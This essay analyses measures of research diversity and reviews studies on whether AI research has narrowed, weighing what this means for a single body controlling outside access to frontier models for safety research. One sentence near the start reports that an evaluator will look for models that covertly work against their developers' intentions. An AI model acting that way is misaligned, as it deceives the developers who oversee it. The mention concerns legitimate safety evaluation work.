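# Narrowing research agendas in AI: the evidence, and what it implies for a single body controlling access to frontier models

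## What it means for a research field to narrow

A research field narrows when its topics or methods become less diverse. Since 2020, several groups have looked for such narrowing in artificial intelligence (AI) research, where the dominant techniques are now those of deep learning, in which large networks of artificial neurons find patterns in very large datasets. Technology companies hold much of the computing power and data that this work needs. AI safety research studies how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it, and some of its experiments need the most capable models, which a handful of companies own. The findings on narrowing bear on whether safety research would shrink to whatever one organisation finds interesting if that organisation decided which safety studies could go ahead on all of these models.

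A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. An *access body* is an organisation that decides which outside researchers may use a frontier model, and for which questions. At present, developers mostly decide this themselves for their own models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let four outside groups examine its internal models, each with a set subject. Apollo Research, for instance, will look for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. Transluce may use only the models, documents and staff that OpenAI has approved beforehand, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) (the magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI). *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility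 Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes a general rule that models at or near the frontier go only to vetted organisations, for vetted purposes. Whoever vets those purposes would be judging research questions.

Researchers who measure narrowing count published papers, not access decisions, so their results are only indirect evidence about the effects of a single body controlling access to frontier models. That evidence is worth little without careful attention to what they count.

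### Variety, balance and disparity

*A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* (Stirling, 2007) finds that ecologists, economists and energy policy researchers use different terms for the same three properties when they measure diversity. *Variety* is the number of categories, which for a research field means the number of topics. *Balance* is how evenly papers are spread over those topics. *Disparity* is how different the topics are from one another. An increase in any one of these means more diversity if the other two stay the same.

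No single measure of diversity is enough. A count of categories leaves out how different they are. In Stirling's example, twenty kinds of beetle make a less diverse community than a smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. A measure of difference alone leaves out how evenly the categories are represented. A country that gets 90% of its energy from one of three very different sources may reasonably count as less diversified than a country that splits its supply equally among three more similar ones.

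Applying this to research requires a way to identify topics and a way to measure how far apart they are. Researchers commonly identify topics with a *topic model*, an algorithm that infers the topics of a set of documents from words that occur together. To measure distance, they look at which topics appear together. *Do synthesis centers synthesize?*, which applies the three properties to scientific publications, treats topics as more disparate the less often they appear in the same publication. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2022), a study of AI preprints up to 2020, uses much the same method.

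### The formulas

Let pᵢ be the share of a field's papers that fall under topic i, so that the shares add up to 1. The *concentration index* is the sum of the squared shares:

C = Σ pᵢ²

C is 1 for a field with a single topic and 1/n for a field with n equally large topics. It is also the probability that two papers drawn at random (with the first put back before the second draw) share a topic. Economists call it the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and American regulators apply it to market shares. Unlike the other measures below, it is higher when a field is less diverse.

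Its inverse, N = 1/C, is easier to interpret. This is the *effective number of topics*, the number of equally large topics that would produce the same index.

*Shannon entropy* uses logarithms in place of squares:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy, in bits, is the average uncertainty about the topic of a randomly chosen paper. Four equal topics give 2 bits and eight give 3, so doubling the number of topics raises entropy by only half, which makes it an awkward measure of diversity. Van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, recommends converting entropy into an effective number of topics by taking its exponential, which is 2 to the power H when logarithms are to base 2. This number doubles when two equally diverse collections with no topics in common are pooled. It is generally higher than 1/C, because the squaring in C gives large topics more weight.

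All of these leave out disparity. The *Rao-Stirling index* puts it in:

D = Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between topics i and j, often scaled from 0 (identical) to 1, and the sum counts each pair of different topics once. Some authors count each pair twice, which doubles every value of D but doesn't affect comparisons. If all the distances equal 1, D is (1 − C)/2 and adds nothing to the concentration index. D adds information when some topics are closer together than others.

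Even so, van Dam found that the Rao-Stirling index can miss a dependency shared by a whole group of topics. For example, three topics might all rely on one dataset, while in another group of three, each pair shares a different dataset. The topics are equally similar pair by pair, so the index is the same for both groups. But losing one dataset could affect all three topics in the first group and only two in the second.

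Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, instead built a measure from only the distances between a set's members. The diversity of a set is the distance from one member to its closest relative in the set, plus the diversity of the remaining members, calculated the same way. The total depends on the order in which members are removed, and the measure is the largest total. It equals the total length of the branches on a family tree. Weitzman (1993), in *What to Preserve?*, applied the measure to the world's fifteen species of crane. The hooded crane is so close genetically to the Eurasian crane (a distance of 0.07 on his scale) that its extinction would reduce diversity only slightly if the Eurasian crane survived. The two crowned cranes are at least 3.36 from each of the other thirteen species, and losing both would remove a whole lineage.

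Weitzman's measure ignores each topic's share of papers, so a topic with one paper contributes as much as the same topic would with ten thousand. Klinger and colleagues point out that an extremely concentrated field can therefore have a very high value, provided that a long tail of unusual minority topics survives. They suggest reading it as a measure of the diversity a field contains, regardless of how its papers are distributed across topics.

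### A field that grows and narrows at once

A hypothetical field publishes 1,000 papers in one year, split 40, 30, 20 and 10% among four topics. Some years later it publishes 10,000, split 70, 10, 10 and 10%.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in all | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Papers on each topic | 400, 300, 200, 100 | 7,000, 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 |
| Concentration index | 0.30 | 0.52 |
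| Effective number of topics (1/C) | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Shannon entropy | 1.85 bits | 1.36 bits |
| Rao-Stirling index, all distances 1 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

The index is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30 for the earlier year and 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52 for the later one. Every measure in the table that depends on shares shows a narrowing. Weitzman's would not change, because the four topics and the distances between them are the same. No topic lost papers, and even the one that fell from 30% of the field to 10% more than tripled in size. The smallest grew tenfold while its share stayed the same.

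A field can narrow in relative terms while everything in it grows, and whether this is a loss depends on the worry. Growing counts should reassure anyone who fears that a line of work and its skills will die out, but shares are the better measure of where the field's attention is going. When a resource is fixed, a smaller share is also a smaller amount. If a company has room for ten outside teams and a topic drops from three places to one, the topic has lost two teams, whatever happens to the number of papers elsewhere. Room may well be short, since *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists strain on companies' internal capacity among the drawbacks of letting more evaluators in.

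The example also shows how much the index depends on where one draws the lines between topics. Suppose that a finer topic model splits the dominant topic of the later year into two halves of 35% each. The index drops from 0.52 to 0.275, below its value in the earlier year, and the field seems to have broadened slightly even though the papers are the same. The Rao-Stirling index partly corrects for this. If the two halves are nearly identical, the distance between them is close to 0, and D stays close to 0.24. But the correction is only as good as the distances, which depend on a judgement about which differences count.

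### Is narrowing a bad thing?

Klinger and colleagues give three reasons for wanting diversity when nobody is sure which approach is best. The most familiar is resilience. If the dominant design turns out to have a defect, a field that has kept working on alternatives can switch to one of them. The paper cites the nuclear industry, where early military demand locked in a light-water reactor design that was less suited to civilian use, and deep learning systems that failed on data unlike their training data. The argument applies fairly directly to safety research. If every group tests for the same kind of failure, they are more likely to all miss another kind.

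Narrowing can also make a field less inclusive, because an approach that works well may not suit everyone. Advertising has abundant data and can tolerate an opaque model, while education has less data and a doctor may need to know why a system recommends what it does. A narrower field also has fewer ideas to combine. Deep learning itself developed from work in both computer science and neuroscience, and AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined deep learning with tree search, a much older technique for looking ahead through possible moves.

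People who worry about narrowing tend to give too little attention to the benefits of convergence. Researchers move to methods that work, and those who gather around the same method can share tools, compare results and waste less time on dead ends. *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, an essay published by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, concedes that the concentration found by Klinger and colleagues "might simply be making research more efficient". Showing harm would require measuring how much resilience, inclusion and creativity the field had lost, which the essay leaves for future work.

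Stirling is equally frank about the price. To diversify deliberately is to put resources into options that one currently rates lower, and it can mean giving up economies of scale and common standards. He adds that talk of diversity is sometimes mere rhetoric, useful to advocates of an otherwise weak position. His way of handling the trade-off is to add the two things together. In its simplest form, the value of a mix of topics is

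V = Σ vᵢ pᵢ + δ D

where vᵢ is the expected worth of work on topic i, D is the Rao-Stirling index, and δ is the weight that one gives to diversity. Take two topics at distance 1, worth 1.0 and 0.8. With δ at 0.2 or less, the best mix puts everything into the better topic. With δ at 0.4 the better topic should get 75%, and with δ at 1 it should get 60%. Two people can agree about the merits of every topic and still want very different fields, because they differ over δ. Low values suit someone who trusts present estimates of what works; high values suit someone who expects surprises.

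Effort also moves to where other people already are, which weakens the case for convergence. Klinger and colleagues cite several economic models of this. In a model by Daron Acemoglu, researchers have strong incentives to work on the dominant technology even though preserving an alternative would be better for everyone, since whoever preserves it cannot capture most of the benefit. Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus modelled firms that race towards whatever pays soonest and neglect lines of research with larger rewards further off. Scale also encourages convergence, as tools and skills build up around the leading design and make it more attractive. Convergence alone is therefore weak evidence of merit. It would help to know whether the alternatives had a fair trial before people left them, but this cannot be determined from topic shares.

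### Two meanings of monoculture

A *research monoculture* is a state in which most of a field uses the same methods, tests or assumptions. Narrowing is a process that can lead to a monoculture, but either can occur without the other. For example, a field might spread its work evenly across a hundred topics and apply one method to all of them. Measures of topic diversity would not detect that monoculture unless the topic model happened to separate methods from subjects.

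The word "monoculture" has another common use in writing about AI, which is easy to confuse with this one. *Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, as when employers all screen applicants with one program. The comparison is with farming, where growing a single crop leaves a whole region vulnerable to one disease. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can do harm even without such a shock. An algorithm can be more accurate than the alternatives for each individual employer, yet the employers' decisions can be worse overall once they all adopt it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a shared algorithm makes it more likely that the same people are rejected everywhere.

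That dispute concerns decisions about individual cases, such as who gets a job or a loan, whereas research monoculture concerns what a field studies and how. A single access body would raise both issues, because one reviewer's mistakes would affect every proposal. But correlated mistakes need not favour any particular topic, so a body could make them without narrowing the field.

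## Topics in AI preprints up to 2020

Klinger and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to measure the diversity of topics across a large body of AI research. Their data end in August 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, so the results cannot reflect the boom in large language models that followed. They released the study in September 2020 and a heavily revised version in January 2022. After comments from reviewers, they changed how they selected AI papers and added robustness tests and an analysis of companies' influence.

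Before the analysis, it was unclear whether fast growth had brought new methods, applications and people into AI or had concentrated research on deep learning.

### From 1.84 million preprints to a list of topics

Klinger and colleagues downloaded all 1.84 million papers then on arXiv, a website where scientists post preprints (papers that have not yet been peer reviewed), along with each paper's title, date, abstract and subject categories. The lack of peer review is a limited drawback here. Earlier work had found that most papers at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, also appear on arXiv. Companies that want to publish a finding before a product launch may post it there and never send it to a journal. Preprint archives also include unconventional work that referees reject, which is an advantage for measuring diversity.

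In the first version of the study, the researchers identified AI papers by starting with four arXiv categories: artificial intelligence, neural and evolutionary computing, and two for machine learning (one under computer science and one under statistics). These hold just under 89,000 papers but miss much of the work on vision and language. So the researchers listed the words most typical of each category, added words that occur in similar contexts, and included papers from other categories whose abstracts used these words often enough. They set the thresholds by hand. Looser thresholds let in economics papers, because economists also write about agents, utilities and preferences, and including such papers would have made AI look more diverse than it was. The final corpus had about 115,000 papers.

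The word lists for three of the four categories consist largely of neural-network terms, which could have tilted the corpus towards deep learning. A vision paper that used a convolutional network would have entered easily, while one that used an older technique might have stayed out. The revised version selects AI papers differently and still reports stagnating diversity, so the finding does not seem to depend on the original word lists. But the choice of boundary clearly affects the mix of topics. In the revised version's validation exercise, a sample of AI papers leaned towards ontologies, evolutionary algorithms and logic, while a set of papers that the researchers label "citations to AI" leaned towards machine translation, object detection and image generation.

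arXiv does not record where authors work. The researchers got affiliations from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of scholarly papers, and matched them to a public register that classes each institution as a company, a university, a government body and so on. National branches of the same organisation count once, and DeepMind counts as part of Google. Just over a million of the 1.84 million papers ended up with an institution. Many of the gaps are in arXiv's early years, and others involve less well-known institutes, some of them in developing countries. The researchers expect these gaps to make measured diversity too low.

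The researchers found topics with topSBM, which treats the corpus as a network. It links words that occur in the same abstracts and treats each densely linked community of words as a topic. Each paper gets a mix of topics. Unlike the older topic models that most such studies use, topSBM chooses the number of topics itself, and it found 750. The researchers then dropped 193 topics that appeared in more than 10% of papers, along with some that were hard to interpret because they had two words or fewer.

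Most of the common topics were academic filler, such as a cluster of "found", "initial", "investigated" and "analyzed". But removing common topics could also hide narrowing. If a single technique had spread to more than a tenth of all AI papers, its topic could have been removed, and the measures would then have excluded the most extreme concentration in the field.

They then calculated the three kinds of diversity measure from the previous section, each with three settings.

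| Measure | First setting | Second setting | Third setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | Concentration index over all topics | Concentration index, counting each paper under its main topic only | Shannon entropy over all topics |
| Weitzman | Cosine distance between topics | Chebyshev distance | Jaccard distance, which uses only whether a topic is present |
| Rao-Stirling | Cosine distance, leaving out minor topics of a paper | Correlation distance, leaving out minor topics | Cosine distance, counting each paper under its main topic only |

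The distances are different formulas for how rarely two topics appear in the same papers. A result that holds under all nine measures probably doesn't come from one arbitrary choice.

### Diversity rose and then levelled off

AI research on arXiv grew rapidly during the 2010s. In the first half of 2020 it made up 20% of everything posted there, and 94% of the AI papers in the corpus date from after 2012. Topic diversity, on the balance and Rao-Stirling measures, rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising around 2017. The share of the most popular topics fell until about 2017, levelled off, and then began to grow.

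The study's findings are weaker than "narrowing" suggests, if narrowing means a fall in diversity. Diversity rose for a long time and then levelled off, with what the researchers call "perhaps even a slight decline" at the end. Their title also has a question mark. Over the 2010s as a whole, AI research became more diverse while deep learning was taking over.

Some of the rise may come from arithmetic, though. Small samples look more concentrated than the field they come from. If a field has a true concentration index C and one draws n papers with one topic each, the expected index of the sample is

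C + (1 − C)/n

In a field with a true index of 0.01, or 100 effective topics, a sample of 200 papers would give an index of about 0.015 on average, or 67 effective topics. A sample of 20,000 would come within half a topic of the true number. There were few AI papers in the early years of arXiv, so diversity then was probably higher than it looks. By 2017 there were many thousands a year and the distortion was negligible. The plateau is therefore more reliable than the climb before it. The late growth in the share of popular topics is more reliable still, because larger samples would lower that share.

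In their later essay for the OECD, the researchers add that 60% of the AI papers date from after 2018. The range of techniques and applications did not widen with this increase, although they say that might have been expected.

Weitzman's measure grew earlier and more smoothly than the other two, and under one setting it was still rising before a drop in 2020, which Klinger and colleagues suspect reflects incomplete data for that year. They treat the disagreement between the measures as an artefact of Weitzman's ignoring topic shares, since a topic with too little activity may not survive. That is a fair reason to prefer the other two for describing where research effort goes. But Weitzman's measure still matters to anyone worried about topics dying out, and on that point the evidence up to 2020 was fairly reassuring, because unusual topics had not disappeared.

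Topics typical of computer vision and language grew quickly during these years, as did security, robotics, information retrieval and the social side of computing, which includes health, education and ethics. Topics typical of arXiv's artificial intelligence category, which lean towards symbolic methods (systems built from explicit rules and logic), lost ground, as did statistical machine learning outside deep learning. Across these broad categories, the field looked more varied by 2020 than before, because most of the activity was no longer in just a few of them. Across several hundred narrower topics, however, it had stopped becoming more varied.

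Topics also moved closer together. Klinger and colleagues built networks for 2013 to 2016 and for 2019 to 2020, linking topics that occur in the same papers. Between the two periods, the average path between topics in the largest connected part of the network fell from 5.8 steps to 5.2, and the longest path fell from 14 steps to 12. They interpret this as a loss of disparity. They could be right, but the later period has far more papers, which gives any two topics more chances to appear in the same paper, and the comparison does not adjust for this.

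### What companies study

Companies make up about 10% of participations in AI papers on arXiv, ten times their share in other fields. A participation is one organisation on one paper, so a paper by two universities and a company counts as three. The company share almost doubled over the decade. Google, Microsoft, IBM, Facebook and Amazon published the most, and the top fifteen companies also included Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, Intel, Nvidia and the German manufacturers Bosch and Siemens.

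The researchers divided the AI papers from after 2015 into those with at least one company author and those with none. The company papers were less diverse on all nine measures. Because there were fewer company papers, and small collections look less diverse, the researchers also drew 30 samples of 1,000 papers from each group for each measure. The company papers were still less diverse on all nine.

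This is the study's best evidence that companies have narrower interests, and it properly accounts for size. But it compares a pool of company papers with a pool of university papers. The company papers come from a fairly small set of firms with similar businesses, and the researchers say a few prolific ones appear to drive the result. The university papers come from all over the world, and one would expect a pool with many more contributors to cover more topics even if a typical university were as specialised as Google. The comparison therefore supports the claim that companies as a group cover less of the field than everyone else as a group. It leaves open whether a given company is narrower than a given university.

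The topics companies publish on closely follow their business. Companies publish relatively more than others on recommendation systems, advertising, software code, and the graphics chips that run deep learning. They also favour reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) and recurrent neural networks. Papers without company authors give relatively more attention to medical imaging, patient care, pandemics, law and ethics, and swarm optimisation, an older technique that searches for solutions with a population of simple agents. Driverless cars are also more of an academic topic, which is surprising given how much companies have spent on them.

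In security research, companies did relatively more work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model, while academics did relatively more on the security of connected devices. Adversarial examples threaten the performance of the deep learning systems that these companies sell. The companies studied failures of their own products and left much of the wider social harm to others. If this pattern carries over to decisions about access, we would expect a company to be generous with some kinds of safety question and less interested in others, though publication counts cannot confirm it.

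### The regression

The researchers also tried to test whether individual companies are narrower than individual universities, which is the question that the pooled samples leave open. In the first version they took the 118 organisations with at least 100 AI papers and measured each one's diversity in 2018, 2019 and 2020. They then fitted a linear model:

diversity = α + β₁ × company + β₂ × log(papers) + β₃ × year + error

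The variable *company* is 1 for companies and 0 for other organisations, so a negative β₁ would mean that companies are narrower than other organisations with the same output. The researchers ran the model for all nine measures, then again with *organisation fixed effects*, which replace the shared α with a separate constant αᵢ for each organisation. This is a standard way to control for characteristics of an organisation that do not change from year to year. The table gives the estimates of β₁, with t-values in brackets. A t-value is the estimate divided by its standard error, and values beyond about 2 in either direction are significant at the 5% level.

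| Measure and setting (2020 version) | Shared constant | Organisation fixed effects |
|---|---|---|
| Balance, first | −0.41 (−3.86) | 0.51 (1.04) |
| Balance, second | −0.19 (−1.58) | 0.88 (1.45) |
| Balance, third | −0.37 (−4.48) | 0.12 (0.32) |
| Weitzman, first | 0.01 (0.33) | −0.34 (−1.75) |
| Weitzman, second | 0.01 (0.34) | −0.33 (−1.71) |
| Weitzman, third | 0.08 (1.30) | −0.16 (−0.68) |
| Rao-Stirling, first | −0.11 (−0.81) | 0.48 (0.63) |
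| Rao-Stirling, second | −0.10 (−0.72) | 0.46 (0.61) |
| Rao-Stirling, third | −0.30 (−2.45) | 0.69 (1.12) |

All nine estimates change sign when the fixed effects are added. Klinger and colleagues took this as a sign of differences between organisations. A simpler explanation is that the data cannot determine β₁ in the second model. Google, for example, was a company from 2018 to 2020, so its own constant already includes the effect of being a company. Adding any number c to β₁ and subtracting c from every company's constant gives exactly the same predictions, so the reported estimate depends on which of these solutions the software picks. The estimates in the right-hand column should be ignored.

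The revised version has 188 organisations and again 18 company coefficients. By the printed t-values, only 5 of the 18 are significant at the 5% level, all under the third setting. That setting has six coefficients, three from models with fixed effects and three from models without, so at least two of the five must come from models with fixed effects. Only the nine coefficients from models without fixed effects can be interpreted, and at most three of these are significant, the same count as in the 2020 version. It is hard to see why the third setting should stand out, since entropy, Jaccard distance and counting each paper under its main topic have little in common.

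The significance stars don't match the t-values in either version. In the 2020 table, the Weitzman coefficient of 0.01 has a star, which means p < 0.1 according to the legend, but its t-value of 0.33 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.74. Anyone who read only the stars would think that every company coefficient was at least weakly significant.

The remaining evidence is weak. In the 2020 version, the six balance and Rao-Stirling estimates with a shared constant are all negative, as one would expect if companies were narrower, and three are significant. But the 354 observations come from measuring 118 organisations three times each, which provides less information than measuring 354 separate organisations. The OECD essay nonetheless states that companies tend to be narrower than universities after controlling for "unobservable organisation-specific factors". A regression of this kind cannot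 show that, because controlling for those factors also removes the difference between companies and universities.

The same table offers only modest support for the claim that organisations have become narrower over time. All twelve year coefficients for balance and Rao-Stirling are negative, but only two are significant at the 5% level, and the Weitzman coefficients are positive. The period is also only three years long, and the last year is incomplete. By far the clearest result is that organisations with more papers cover more topics.

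### Elite universities

Klinger and colleagues also used the organisations' constants to rank them by how diverse their research is, given their output. Google and Microsoft rank as narrow, followed by MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford, alongside other American and Chinese technology companies. Smaller universities outside the United States tend to be more diverse.

The regression's flaw affects only part of this ranking. Comparisons between universities still make sense, because the company variable is zero for all of them. A company's position relative to a university is unreliable, because it depends on how the software split the company effect. Even among universities, the researchers warn that the confidence intervals are wide and that most of the differences are not statistically significant.

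The 2020 version includes a second source of evidence. The researchers used a language model to turn each abstract into a list of numbers that represents its content, averaged these for each organisation, and plotted the organisations on a map. The big American technology companies form one cluster. The elite American universities form another, with Toronto and Oxford, and a third contains Chinese universities and companies. Smaller institutions are scattered more widely. The researchers caution that only short distances on such a map are meaningful, so it shows which organisations resemble each other better than it shows how far apart the clusters are.

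If research at elite universities is narrow, doing research outside companies is not enough to make it diverse. According to the OECD essay, these universities are also the companies' main collaborators, a sign of homogenisation at the top of the field. But researchers trained in the same few places and competing for the same conferences might have converged even without industry. Klinger and colleagues mention both the collaborations and publication races as possible causes and do not try to separate them. The cause matters for any plan to make research more varied by handing decisions to independent academics. If the academics come from a handful of elite departments, their interests may be close to those of the companies they replace.

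### Citations and influence

By 2020 the leading companies' share of AI papers was falling. In the mid-2000s, when there were few AI papers on arXiv, almost 60% of them involved one of the fifteen most active companies. That share was around 25% between 2015 and 2019, and just under 20% in the first months of 2020. It fell because everyone else was publishing more, not because the companies were publishing less.

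Diversity stalled even as the company share fell, which is hard to explain if companies' narrow interests were the direct cause. Companies could still be responsible if they influence what other people work on, and the revised version uses citations to look for that influence. AI papers involving companies had 26.5 citations on average, against 13.6 for the rest.

Companies might work on topics that attract more citations, so the researchers also controlled for topic. They used a Poisson regression, the usual model for counts. The coefficient for company involvement was between 0.76 and 0.90, depending on the specification. Exponentiated, this means that papers with company involvement received about 2.1 to 2.5 times as many citations as comparable papers without it.

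A gap this large is hard to dismiss, but it has several possible explanations. Companies hire well-known researchers, have the money for large experiments and release software that others then have to cite. A few famous papers can also raise an average considerably. None of these explanations requires companies to set other researchers' agendas. Citing a paper also does not mean adopting its topic. A hospital researcher who applies Google's language model to patient records cites Google while working on something Google neglects. The OECD essay claims only that the citations are consistent with companies shaping the field, both through their own papers and by providing a foundation for others' work.

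### The limits that the researchers admit, and their policy advice

Klinger and colleagues say that their study describes the field and does not identify causes. They say it is a tacit assumption, still to be tested, that the prominence of companies shapes the field's direction. They list other possible causes, including the movement of staff between universities and industry, academic races to publish, and public money spent on winning an international race in AI. Their analysis also uses a single source and experimental methods of reading text, and they propose to repeat it with patents, peer-reviewed papers and open-source software. In the OECD essay they add that they could look only at published research. This leaves a serious gap in the evidence on companies, which can keep commercially valuable or embarrassing work private.

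"A Narrowing of AI Research?" also questions whether diversity is worth having. It suggests that some of the variety in academic AI may be dysfunctional, because researchers may keep using old methods out of inertia or because they lack the skills and equipment for newer ones. In that case, the greater diversity of universities would partly reflect a lack of resources, and giving them better computers would make the field less diverse and more productive. The paper's counterexample is backpropagation, the algorithm that trains neural networks. It had little practical use for decades, but it became the basis of deep learning because some people kept working on it. In 1995, nobody could have known whether they were right to persist.

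They still think there is a case for policies to preserve diversity, but say they lack the evidence to recommend specific ones with confidence. Their options include giving academics enough computing power to work independently of companies, slowing the movement of researchers into industry, and changing how funders assess proposals so that unusual ideas have a better chance. These policies face three obstacles.

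Governments have weak incentives to support alternatives to the technology that already works. They want economic results soon, and the idea of a global race makes it riskier to invest in anything else. The benefits of supporting an alternative may also go to another country. Governments could solve this by coordinating, but the perceived race makes them less willing to.

Funders also lack information about which neglected lines of research are promising and which are neglected for good reason. Applicants know more about this, and they have a strong incentive to present their work as a unique contribution to diversity. Ideas outside the mainstream are harder to judge, so funders are likely to waste money. An organisation that vetted safety proposals would have the same difficulty, especially with the proposals least familiar to its reviewers.

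The last obstacle is that most public research budgets are small next to those of the large technology companies, so grants for neglected topics are unlikely to change the overall direction of the field. Klinger and colleagues suggest changing the companies' incentives as well, for example with penalties for algorithmic failures, taxes on the environmental cost of AI, and limits on the use of personal data. Each of these would make today's data-intensive methods more expensive relative to the alternatives, without requiring officials to choose among those alternatives.

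## Topic counts from 1990 to 2025

Researchers would need a different set of papers to confirm the plateau that Klinger and colleagues found, and papers published after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 to learn whether it still holds. Several groups have since done part of this, but apparently none has applied a standard diversity index to a broad collection of AI papers that spans the release.

### Half a million papers up to 2021

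Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, come closest to providing an independent check. They mainly wanted to explain how countries come to specialise in particular topics, but they also measured topic shares. They analysed 494,311 papers published from 1990 to 2021 in 41 conferences and 139 journals. Their topic model requires the researcher to choose the number of topics. They compared seven settings between 50 and 500, chose 150, and report that their results also hold with 100 and 200.

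They measured how unequal the topics were with the *Gini coefficient*, which economists use for incomes. For n topics it is

G = Σ |pᵢ − pⱼ| / 2n

where the sum counts each pair of topics twice. G is 0 if every topic has the same share and close to 1 if one topic out of many has almost everything. For the hypothetical field with four topics, it rises from 0.25 in the earlier year to 0.45 in the later one.

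Inequality among the AI topics fell until about 2012 and then began to rise. Zhou and colleagues suggest that deep learning overshadowed other topics, and describe the pattern as consistent with the narrowing that Klinger and colleagues reported. That description is fair for the end of the period, but the two studies' results differ for 2012 to 2017, when diversity rose strongly in the preprints while the topics in journals and conferences were already becoming less equal.

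The journals and conferences are probably a better guide to that period than arXiv. Researchers in areas such as computer vision began routinely posting preprints during the 2010s, which would have made arXiv more varied even if the research itself had not changed. A fixed list of venues avoids this problem, but Zhou and colleagues took theirs from recent rankings, so it probably leaves out venues that closed early. Their topic model also learned its topics from all the years together, and most of the text is recent because the field grew so much. The model should therefore split recent subjects more finely than old ones, which would make recent years look more equal, but inequality still rose after 2012.

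Concentration in AI has also reversed before. The multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network, was the most popular topic of the early 1990s and then gradually lost its lead, while inequality across the field fell. Zhou and colleagues class 45 topics as rising, 71 as stable and 34 as declining. Deep neural networks are now among the rising topics, so the field seems to have gathered around neural networks twice.

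The paper gives no figure for the rise in inequality. Its data stop in 2021, so they support the claim that AI research was already narrowing before ChatGPT but provide no evidence about what happened afterwards.

### The surge in language models

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) covers the missing years with keyword counts from 80,814 papers accepted between 2017 and 2025 at five leading conferences: ACL for language, CVPR for computer vision, and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS for machine learning in general. Two families of topics grew abruptly, one on large language models (the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals) and the other on diffusion models, which generate images and video by removing noise step by step. The table gives the published counts and the shares calculated from them.

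| | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers at the five conferences | 8,733 | 12,121 | 19,800 |
| Papers with a "language model" keyword | under 340 | 944 | 3,720 |
| Share of all papers | under 3.9% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Papers on diffusion models | 128 | 757 | 2,101 |
| Share of all papers | 1.5% | 6.2% | 10.6% |

The share of papers with a "language model" keyword rose about fivefold in three years. The share for diffusion models peaked at 11.8% in 2024 and fell the following year, even though the number of papers was still rising. Khanbayov and Kurban contrast both with reinforcement learning, which grew steadily from about 138 papers in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025. Its share rose only from 5.6% to 6.1%. A paper can belong to more than one family, so these percentages cannot be added together.

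The same study gives a much lower figure of 1,296 papers in 2025, or 6.5% of the total, for the exact label "large language models". The larger count includes every paper with a keyword containing "language model", so it also covers vision-language models and pre-trained language models. Khanbayov and Kurban's ranking of topics lists "large language model" and "large language models" separately, in first and second place.

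New sub-topics are also multiplying within the dominant topic. The number of papers on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers, rose from one in 2023 to 97 in 2025. The number of papers labelled "reasoning" rose from 47 to 216 in one year.

As in the four-topic example, the index depends heavily on whether all this is treated as a single topic. If each paper had only one topic, a topic with 18.8% of papers would add 0.035 to the concentration index, which would limit the effective number of topics to 28, however varied the other 81% of papers were. Splitting that topic into twenty equal sub-topics would raise the limit to 566. Which treatment is more accurate depends on how much a paper on retrieval has in common with a paper on reasoning, which keyword counts do not measure.

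Keywords also mix subjects with methods. A researcher who used a specialised network for translation in 2019 would probably have chosen the keyword "neural machine translation". If the same researcher now uses a large language model for translation, they may choose "large language models" instead, and the count for translation would fall even though work on translation had not. That would be a loss of diversity in methods, which is closer to the research monoculture described earlier than to a shrinking list of subjects.

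Some older subjects seem to have lost ground. Neural machine translation peaked at ACL in 2019, with 64 papers, and has been flat since 2022. The conference accepted 1,651 papers in 2022 and 4,547 in 2025, so a topic with a flat count lost almost two thirds of its share. Khanbayov and Kurban report that several other traditional language tasks, such as working out which sense of a word a writer intended, have levelled off or declined in absolute numbers. The five largest topics' share of ACL papers grows every year. NeurIPS looks healthier, since established subjects such as optimisation and graph neural networks still have many papers, although their shares are falling.

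The authors call this "topical consolidation". They have good evidence that a few themes grew much faster than the rest, but they do not calculate a diversity index for the five conferences. Sub-topics also multiplied, so it is uncertain whether research became more concentrated overall. The corpus also excludes workshops, where new topics often appear first.

Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, found much the same topics growing and declining in 104,482 papers from 22 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Reasoning, handling long texts and training models to follow human preferences each passed 200 papers a year by 2025, while machine translation and graph-based methods were flat or declining. They give no measure of diversity for the field either, and their coverage is uneven. For 2020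 they have only 264 papers from the group of conferences that includes NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, whereas Khanbayov and Kurban count 1,898 at NeurIPS alone. Some of the growth in this corpus since 2020 is therefore due to more complete collection of papers.

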